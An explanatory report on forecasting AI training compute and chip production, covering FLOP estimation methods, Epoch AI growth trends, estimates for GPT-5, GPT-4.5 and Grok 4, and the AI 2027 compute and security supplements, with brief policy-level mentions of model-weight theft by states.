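# Forecasting AI training compute and the security of model weights

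## What do these forecasts cover, and which terms do they use?

Forecasts of AI training compute estimate how much computing power companies and states will have for training AI models. Forecasts of model-weight security estimate how well the holders of those models will protect them from theft. Researchers in AI governance use both to judge who will be able to build or run the most capable systems, which they call frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development.

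An organisation can get an unpublished frontier model in two main ways. It can train its own, which takes a very large stock of specialised chips running for months, or it can copy the file that somebody else's training produced. A forecast based only on chip counts will rule out a country with few chips, even if its intelligence service can copy the leader's best model. Considering only theft can overstate what such a country can do, because a stolen model is useless without enough chips to run it.

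The two subjects also affect each other. More training compute tends to mean larger models, whose weight files take longer to smuggle out over a connection of a given speed. Protecting the weights can in turn slow training. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the simplest robust defence would be to close every fast connection out of a company's datacentres, but that datacentres training a model together need those connections to exchange updates.

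### The basic terms

A computer trains a model by adding and multiplying decimal numbers. One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a training run is the model's training compute. Forecasters write these large totals in powers of ten, where 1e25 means a 1 followed by 25 zeros. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from April 2025, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2e25 FLOP.

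Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 1e15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) rates the H100's successor, the B200, at 2.5e15, so one B200 counts as 2.5 H100e. The unit measures only processing speed, so it works well for training but less well for running finished models, which is often limited by how fast a chip can read its memory.

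No chip works at its full rated speed for long, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. Dean mostly assumes 30 or 40 per cent, but one finer breakdown uses 35 per cent for the first stage of training and 20 per cent for the later stage. At 40 per cent, a single H100 would need about 1,600 years to perform the 2e25 operations used to train GPT-4, while 20,000 H100s would need about a month.

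Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to favour the kinds of attempts that scored well. Training compute covers both stages. Dean estimates that in 2024 OpenAI put about 60 per cent of its training compute into pre-training and the rest into reinforcement learning.

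Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It uses the same pool of chips as training, so a company's total stock is always larger than what it can use for training. To show the scale of inference, Dean cites a February 2024 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated 100 billion words a day.

Training produces a long list of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Two trillion weights stored at one byte each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Two versions of a table in *Security Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025) list the size of a frontier model at the end of 2024 as one terabyte and two terabytes. Security researchers use the term exfiltration for copying such a file out of the place where it is meant to stay.

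The chips and the weights both sit in datacentres, which are buildings or campuses that supply thousands of chips with power, cooling and fast connections. The largest known datacentre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated in November 2026).

### Three ways of making a forecast

The simplest forecasting method is to fit a curve to past data and extend it. This requires no theory of what drives the trend, so it can't predict when the trend will change. Epoch AI's data on chip sales show a recent change. The computing power that chip makers sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over two years, the 2023 rate would multiply the computing power sold per quarter by 36, while the later rate would multiply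 it by a little over 6.

A trend can also hold without answering the question people are asking. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two problems with their own forecasts of AI capability, which extended a measure of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. They did not know what task length would amount to full automation of coding, and people disagreed strongly about whether the curve should steepen, which led to very different dates. Compute forecasts suffer less from the first problem because a FLOP is a fixed unit, but disagreement about the shape of the curve affects them just as much.

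Another method starts from how much factories can produce. Dean splits growth in the world's stock of AI computing power into how much faster each chip gets for its size and how many chips the industry can make. For the number of chips, he looks at three stages of production, the slowest of which limits output: the silicon wafers, the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one chip, and the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data. This method can reveal a coming slowdown that past data would not, because factories take years to build and their owners announce expansions in advance.

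The weakness of this method is that it multiplies several factors, so an error in any one of them carries through to the result. An annual growth factor that is 10 per cent too high makes the level a third too high after three years. The forecaster may also have picked the wrong bottleneck or overlooked one. The inputs are also less certain than they look. Dean starts from the expansion plans of the dominant suppliers, TSMC for packaging and SK Hynix for memory, and assumes that the rest of the market will expand as they do. He then guesses that both firms will beat their plans, and takes back part of that gain because newer chips are harder to make. A reader can check the plans against the companies' announcements, but both adjustments rest on Dean's judgement.

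When no data series exists, forecasters ask people for estimates. Nobody publishes a yearly count of attempts to steal model weights, so Dean used anonymous polls from two workshops on AI security, one in Berkeley in November 2024 with 30 participants and one online in January 2025 with ten. About nine in ten participants answered. That leaves about nine answers from the online workshop, so one person changing from "impossible" to "certain" would raise that group's average by about 11 percentage points. People who attend a workshop on AI security have probably thought about the threat more than most engineers have, and they may rate it higher. It is impossible to tell from the polls how much their answers reflect expertise and how much they reflect who chose to attend.

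Dean also adjusted some of the answers. One question was whether the US government would find out within a month if a foreign state stole a frontier model in 2027. The average answer was just under even odds. Dean raised it slightly, reasoning that the government would be more attentive in a world with very fast AI progress, and then wrote a scenario in which Washington finds out in time. This is a reasonable way to write a coherent story, but the event in the story is no longer what the participants forecast.

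### Who produces the forecasts

Epoch AI, a research group, supplies much of the data. Its dashboard tracks the compute used to train frontier models, the chips sold each quarter, the price of computing power and the size of the largest datacentres. Other forecasters use this data. Dean, for example, takes his assumption about yearly improvements in chip efficiency from Epoch AI and checks it against the published specifications of upcoming chips.

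The security scale comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defines five matching levels of protection. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), extends the scheme to the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These are harder to secure than weights because no single file contains them and a short conversation can reveal some of them.

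The AI Futures Project combines both subjects. It is a small research nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and funded by donations and grants. *AI 2027* was its first large project.

### AI 2027 and its two supplements

*AI 2027* is a scenario that follows one possible course of events month by month, with numbers, and does not claim that this course is more likely than not. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote it. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and wrote two endings, one in which the United States and China race and one in which development slows down. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI that matches humans in all areas, but that their median dates were somewhat later, so the year in the title was not their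 central estimate.

The companies in the story have invented names. OpenBrain is the leading American developer, three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its name was invented to avoid singling out a real firm, though Dean's compute figures start from what was known about OpenAI. DeepCent is the leading Chinese developer, and Kokotajlo and Lifland name DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms it stands in for.

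OpenBrain numbers its models. Agent-0 is its public model in late 2025, and Agent-1 is good at helping with AI research. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 and continues to train it every day. China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027. Agent-3 surpasses the best human programmers. In Dean's table of training runs, Agent-4 is in training from August to December 2027. By then, AI systems do most of the research. Dean expects no large new pre-training runs in 2027, so he counts the compute for Agent-3 and Agent-4 as additions to an existing model.

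Dean wrote the supplements on compute and security, both from April 2025. The compute supplement has five parts: chip production, the distribution of chips among companies and countries, how a leading company uses its chips, how many AI researchers it could run, and the resulting training runs, costs and power needs. In his summary, Dean calls production and distribution "relatively informed and independent of the AI 2027 scenario" and says the other three parts depend far more on the scenario's rapid progress. However, the labels at the head of each part mark only the part on uses as a best guess and the other four as "uncertain but informed".

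The summary is the better guide. The calculation of how many AI researchers a company could run takes its share of chips from the part Dean calls a guess and its model sizes from the scenario, in which AI systems discover ways to shrink models. The training runs for 2027 depend on the same guess about how chips are used. Even the informed parts depend a little on the scenario. Dean raises the efficiency of the average chip in 2027 by about a tenth because he expects AI to help design chips by then. In his distribution of chips, he also assumes that AI revenue keeps growing steeply and that China merges its AI companies into one national effort.

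The security supplement depends more on the scenario. It follows the racing ending through December 2027, and its dates for better protection depend on the theft of Agent-2, the government's reaction, and AI systems taking over enough research for OpenBrain to cut most of its staff off from its secrets. The figures up to the end of 2026 depend much less on these events. The scenario makes the same distinction, and describes its forecasts up to then as mostly straight-line extrapolation.

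How far readers can rely on the conditional parts therefore depends on how fast AI has actually progressed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they raised to about 75 per cent in a preliminary update that July. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that even this kind of measure makes the scenario look more accurate than it is, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of real research work than benchmarks suggest. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had by then moved in the opposite direction and expected the explosive phase in 2027 "after all".

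## How fast has training compute grown?

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen about 10,000-fold over the period. Many forecasts start from this trend. But developers rarely publish the compute behind their models, so the trend is based on outsiders' estimates. Some of those estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the newest and largest runs are the hardest to estimate.

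### Two ways to estimate a training run

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One counts the operations the model needs, and the other counts the operations the chips could have performed.

The first method starts with a single weight, also called a parameter. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much as the forward step. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues therefore multiply the forward cost by three, which gives six operations per parameter per token:

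training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 1e11 × 3e13 = 1.8e25 FLOP, a little less than GPT-4 took.

The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 800 billion parameters that uses an eighth of them at a time takes about as much compute to train as a model that uses all of its 100 billion. Putting the total parameter count into the formula would give a result eight times too high.

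This method works well when the developer publishes both numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, and rates the estimate high-precision because it could use the parameter count and the size of the training data. For a closed model, outsiders have to guess both, and the two errors multiply. The formula also misses much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own attempts at each task and the operations used to generate them aren't reflected in the size of the training data.

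The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A four-month training run on 100,000 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation takes about 3e26 FLOP. At full speed, the chips perform 1e20 operations per second, and four months is about 10.5 million seconds.

Outsiders can often work out how many chips a datacentre holds from sources such as satellite images and building permits. It is harder to learn how many of those chips were used in a particular run, and for how long. Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation too. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent typical for large runs and, where a developer reports nothing, uses a figure from comparable models of the same period. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on Nvidia's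 H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower connections between chips.

They assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of that time generating text, which makes poor use of their processors. Their main text gives 5 to 20 per cent and their appendix 1 to 10 per cent, which shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about this number. If the run in the example spent half its time on reinforcement learning at 5 per cent utilisation, its total would fall from about 3.2e26 to 1.8e26 FLOP.

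The number format used in training adds another uncertainty. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Two runs on the same chips for the same time can therefore differ by a factor of two in FLOP, with the higher count coming from less precise arithmetic.

When too little is known for either method, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. When Epoch tested this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model. Even with more data, the method couldn't detect a model that became better with less compute, because it assumes that a better score means more compute. Epoch doesn't use it for reasoning models,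 which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### From OpenAI's 2018 estimate to fivefold a year

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported a much higher growth rate than today's figure. It covered the largest training runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Over that period, compute grew by a factor of more than 300,000. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

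Carey (2018) soon argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at this rate would become unaffordable, and the rate did not last. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If OpenAI's trend had continued, it would have used about 500 times as much.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) explained what had gone wrong with OpenAI's estimate. It covered 123 models, where OpenAI had used 15. It found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. In late 2015, however, a few large companies began to train models that needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time.

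AlphaGo Zero was one of these exceptional models, and AlexNet was an ordinary one from before the split, so a line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is steeper than the trend within either group. A line from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 would show almost no growth, and one analyst had reported a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

For the large models alone, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of about ten months, based on 16 models, with a plausible range from under eight months to 17. They first chose these models by intuition and justified the choice statistically afterwards, and they said they were not confident in the distinction between large models and the rest. The correction to OpenAI's figure was better supported. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* concluded that many earlier analyses had relied on OpenAI's figure and so had assumed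 progress about twice as fast as it was.

By 2024, Epoch AI had tripled its number of compute estimates and replaced the two groups with a simpler definition. A frontier model was now one of the ten largest at the time of its release. Even so, the growth rate depended on what Epoch counted:

| Models and period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| All notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× |
| Frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× |
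| Frontier models after about 2018, without two AlphaGo programs | 4.2× |
| The same, with the two AlphaGo programs | 3.3× |
| Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× |
| Largest language models, mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× |

Two unusual game-playing programs lower the recent frontier growth rate from 4.2 to 3.3. The rate for language models, 9.5, is high because they started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020. Their growth then slowed to about fivefold. The current figure continues this last row of the table.

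Epoch AI also tested whether such a rate would have predicted the training compute of later models. GPT-3 used 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. Fourfold annual growth from there gives 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and fivefold growth gives 3e25. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2e25, between the two.

Epoch chose these growth rates after GPT-4 came out. As a fairer test, it also calculated the rates that a forecaster would have found in June 2020, which ranged from 3.2 for all notable models to 6.9 for frontier models. Extrapolating at these rates gives GPT-4 a training compute of between about 8e24 and 7e25. The true value falls inside this range, but the top of the range is almost nine times the bottom. A forecast made today for 2029 should have error bars about that wide.

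The statistical uncertainty about the current trend is smaller. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year, which compounds to between 64-fold and 216-fold over three years. This interval describes how well the trend line fits past models and doesn't include the chance that the trend will change.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A training run uses more compute if it has more chips, has faster chips or lasts longer. Epoch AI measured all three factors for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from their logarithms. More chips account for about 40 per cent, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for about a quarter.

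The three rates multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch measured for total compute over the same period. The figures differ because many developers disclose only one of the three numbers, so each rate comes from a somewhat different set of models. Better utilisation may have contributed a little, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left it out. Among the five largest models at any time, the number of chips mattered more, accounting for nearly half of the growth.

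Longer training runs add compute without more or faster chips, which require factories, electricity and money. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI expects this source of growth to run out, because it calculates that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense.

Training runs have an optimal length because chips and training methods keep improving. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train but commits it to older chips and methods. The useful output of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), where g is the rate of improvement, and is largest when L = 1/g.

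Epoch's central estimates are that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 4.05 a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4. The best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months.

Because these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI puts the limit on run length between 6 and 14 months. If runs keep lengthening at the present rate, they will reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without the factor of 1.4 from longer runs, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Over three years, it would grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster or by spreading a run over several datacentres.

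The date is less certain than it looks from the calculation, which assumes that a company keeps the same chips and methods throughout a run. Epoch itself notes that engineers can add new chips to a run already under way. A company can also keep training an existing model for years, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and improve its methods as it goes. It is then unclear when a run starts or ends, so the length of a run becomes a much less meaningful measure.

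### GPT-5 and the shift to reinforcement learning

Before GPT-5, each new generation of OpenAI's numbered models used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

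Epoch AI's explanation begins with post-training, for which most language models used around a hundredth as much compute as for pre-training until about September 2024. Developers then found ways to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. Epoch estimates that with these methods, a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Its figure for post-training before September 2024 is far lower than Dean's estimate that OpenAI put 40 per cent of its 2024 training compute into reinforcement learning, but Dean's estimate covers a whole company and Epoch's a typical model.

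Epoch imagines a GPT-4.5 that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would have been enough for the same overall performance. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI might have built a still better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, and Epoch attributes its decision not to do so to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which take longer on a large model, and suitable tasks, which people have to design. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster, because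 a smaller Anthropic model did better.

The evidence for the comparison is indirect, since OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, is quoted in *GPT 4.5* as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Outside estimates of the run's size differ widely. Epoch AI inferred 6.4e25 FLOP from the model's test scores, while one unofficial estimate based on the likely number of chips is near 6e26. Epoch's figure may be too low because GPT-4.5 scored worse than a model of its size should have. Epoch's confidence that GPT-4.5 was the larger run is therefore based mostly on its account of OpenAI's choices.

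GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI, whereas fivefold annual growth would have brought them to about 56 times. The fivefold trend describes the largest models, which for a while were not the best ones. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more compute than most of its rivals but did not clearly beat them on benchmarks. Forecasters therefore can't predict how capable AI will be from the compute of the largest run alone.

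Epoch expected this period to be short. At the beginning, post-training was so small that tripling it added only about 2 per cent to the cost of a model. Once it is as large as pre-training, tripling it doubles the total. By one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of pre-training, it would catch up in eight months. After that, further increases in reinforcement learning would require total compute to grow again.

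Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good data or tasks. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but without an official compute figure, the forecast can't be checked directly.

The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that OpenAI never released. The share was about 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher.

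GPT-5's training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### The largest known runs

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 1e26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that its training used 4.6e26 FLOP. The largest known training run produced its successor, Grok 4, in July 2025 and used about 5e26 FLOP, also by Epoch's estimate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run grew about 4.3-fold a year, towards the lower end of Epoch's interval.

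The figure for Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running for a little over 100 days. It based this on what it knew about Grok-3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, drawn from public statements that it calls vague. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, that many chip-hours would yield about 8.9e26 operations. To reach the estimated 5e26, the chips must have run at 56 per cent utilisation, which is above Epoch's typical range, or have done some of the work on 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent, the same chip-hours would give 3.5e26, less than the estimate for Grok-3.

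xAI said that it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok-3, as Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported. The two estimates can't show how much this added. They differ by only 4e25, which is less than the likely error in either.

A summary on Epoch AI's website in September 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by then. The summary may have been out of date, since the datacentre it listed as the largest, at 700,000 H100e, was less than half the size of Colossus 2. But the gap is probably mainly due to secrecy. There are no official estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so the public data can't show whether growth really slowed or larger runs went undisclosed.

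Online commentators guess that the largest training runs of 2026 are around 1.3e27 FLOP, working backwards from electrical power. One such calculation is based on the one to two gigawatts of computing capacity that each leading company probably had in late 2025. It rests on the assumptions that a single pre-training run used 300 megawatts of this, enough for about 200,000 H100s, and lasted three months at 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers.

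Each of these inputs is an assumption, and small changes to them can greatly alter the result. With 30 per cent utilisation, the estimate drops to about 9.5e26. With 40 per cent utilisation but 16-bit numbers, it drops to about 6e26, hardly more than was used for Grok 4. These assumptions make it plausible that somebody has passed 1e27, but they are not evidence that anybody has.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether a model trained with at least 1e27 FLOP will appear before 1 June 2027, with separate forecasts for American and other developers. If the fivefold annual trend holds, an American developer should easily reach that threshold. Starting from Grok 4, the largest training run would have passed it around the end of 2025 and would be about ten times above it by the deadline.

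The rules could produce a different answer. If a developer makes its own statement, that settles the question. Otherwise the organisers rely on Epoch AI's estimates, however speculative, and consult other experts only if Epoch stops making them. A company could therefore pass 1e27 FLOP in secret, and the question would stay open until Epoch estimated the model's compute. For developers outside the United States, the threshold itself is the main obstacle. In Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, the largest estimate for a Chinese model was 3.6e25 FLOP, for GLM-4-Plus. Reaching 1e27 would require a run nearly 28 times as large, or about two years of fivefold annual growth.

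## How many AI chips can be made?

Training compute can keep growing only if factories produce more and faster chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that manufactures other companies' designs, makes nearly all the processors and joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In April 2025, *AI 2027*'s compute supplement projected that the industry's output would slightly more than double each year. According to sales data, growth since then has been slightly faster, although factories have not been able to meet demand.

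### From wafer to finished chip

TSMC makes processors on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the same circuit, then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. Chipmakers name each generation of this process after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The leading AI chips of 2025 came from the 5 nm and 3 nm generations. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's production in these generations. Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use chips made on these kinds of wafer.

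High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix developed it first and, by Dean's estimate, has about 60 per cent of the market. Stacks are growing from 8 layers to 12 and 16, which makes them harder to produce.

Advanced packaging then joins the parts. TSMC's method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before, so a shortage at either step affects sales months later.

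Every AI chip needs dies, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits output. Suppose that in one quarter there are enough dies for 3 million chips, enough packaging for 2 million and enough memory for 1.5 million. The industry can then finish 1.5 million chips. Making more dies would not raise that number, and making more memory would raise it only to 2 million, where packaging would become the limit.

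### AI 2027's production model

Dean calculates each year's output by multiplying two numbers:

H100e produced = chip area produced × average chip efficiency

He measures area in H100-sized chips, so a chip twice as large as an H100 counts as two. Efficiency is processing speed per unit of area, with the H100 at 1. Nvidia's B200, for example, is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and about twice as large, which gives it an efficiency of 1.25. Separating area from efficiency matters because a designer can make a chip faster by making it bigger, and a bigger chip uses more of a factory's capacity.

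He assumes that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, following Epoch AI's trend. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 and 2.4 times as large, which would make it 2.5 times as efficient. Three years of growth at the trend rate gives nearly the same figure, 2.46.

For area, Dean assumes that packaging and memory are the limits. Capacity for each had reportedly grown 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging by only 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for its memory to grow at the same rate. Dean guesses that capacity for both will grow faster than this, doubling each year, then divides by 1.2 to allow for harder manufacturing. The result is 1.67, which he rounds to 1.65, close to the suppliers' own expectations.

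Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives about 2.23, and he uses 2.25. His projections in millions are:

| Year | Chip area (H100-sized chips) | Average efficiency | H100e produced | Stock at end of year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 | 0.90 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1.22 | 11 | 18 |
| 2026 | 16 | 1.64 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 25 | 2.40 | 60 | 100 |

In 2025, the industry makes the equivalent of 9 million H100-sized chips. The average chip is 1.22 times as efficient as an H100, so these chips have the combined speed of about 11 million H100s (9 million × 1.22).

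The table lists a stock of 18 million chips, slightly less than the 19.5 million implied by the yearly figures (8.5 million for 2024 plus 11 million). Rounding or retired chips could account for the difference.

Dean presents the 2.25 figure as the growth of the world's stock, but he derives it from the growth of yearly production. The two growth rates are equal only when production has grown at a steady rate for a long time. In his table, the stock grows 2.1-fold in 2025 and 2.5-fold in 2027.

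### Comparing the projection with sales

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e. It was released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch's figure is a minimum, and the Nvidia accounts it used ran only to October, so the figure does not necessarily conflict with Dean's 18 million for the end of 2025.

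Later in January, Epoch AI produced a table of quarterly sales that allows a closer comparison. Its estimates add up to about 18 million H100e sold since the start of 2022, even though the last quarter includes only about a month of Nvidia's sales and none of AMD's. If the whole industry sold as much in that quarter as in the one before, the stock reached about 20 million.

| Millions of H100e | Dean | Epoch AI's estimates, added up | With a full last quarter |
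|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | 11.2 | about 13.5 |
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 | 18.1 | about 20 |

On these figures, Dean's projection for 2025 production was about a fifth too low. His stock figure is closer because he started from a larger stock. He counts any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100, whereas Epoch's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for other designers.

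Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That rate should be compared with the growth in Dean's figures for yearly production, which is 2.2-fold in 2025, 2.3-fold in 2026 and 2.4-fold in 2027. Epoch described an older figure of 3.3-fold as growth in total capacity, but calculated it from quarterly sales, including the surge of 2023.

There is no full count for 2026 yet. If sales only doubled from about 13.5 million, they would reach 27 million, slightly above Dean's 25 million. If they followed the 2.5-fold trend, they would reach about 34 million and bring the stock above 50 million, compared with Dean's 40 million. Some of the latest data point to fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPU processors doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when they reached 2 million H100e.

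Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth is slowing, though it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun to ship Rubin but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its July quarter.

### How revenue becomes a chip count

Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but rarely the number of chips it has sold. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that number from the revenue. It splits the revenue among chip models using remarks by Nvidia's executives, then divides each part by an estimated average price.

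The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the price. Epoch's price range for a B200, in the form Nvidia mostly sells, is $33,000 to $42,000. Revenue of $10 billion would mean 303,000 chips at the low price or 238,000 at the high one. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 760,000 or 600,000 H100e. Some of the revenue comes from complete servers and a little from software, so if Epoch attributes too much of it to chips, it overcounts them.

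Epoch AI's estimates can be checked directly against one disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. It undercounts Blackwell chips by about 1.15 million H100e and overcounts Hopper chips by about 0.3 million H100e, so its estimate is about 0.85 million H100e too low, or 5 per cent of the total stock.

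Huang, using round numbers, put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip. Epoch estimates about $126 billion from the published revenue, or roughly $30,000 a chip. Epoch could not fully explain the difference and kept its price ranges wide enough to include both figures.

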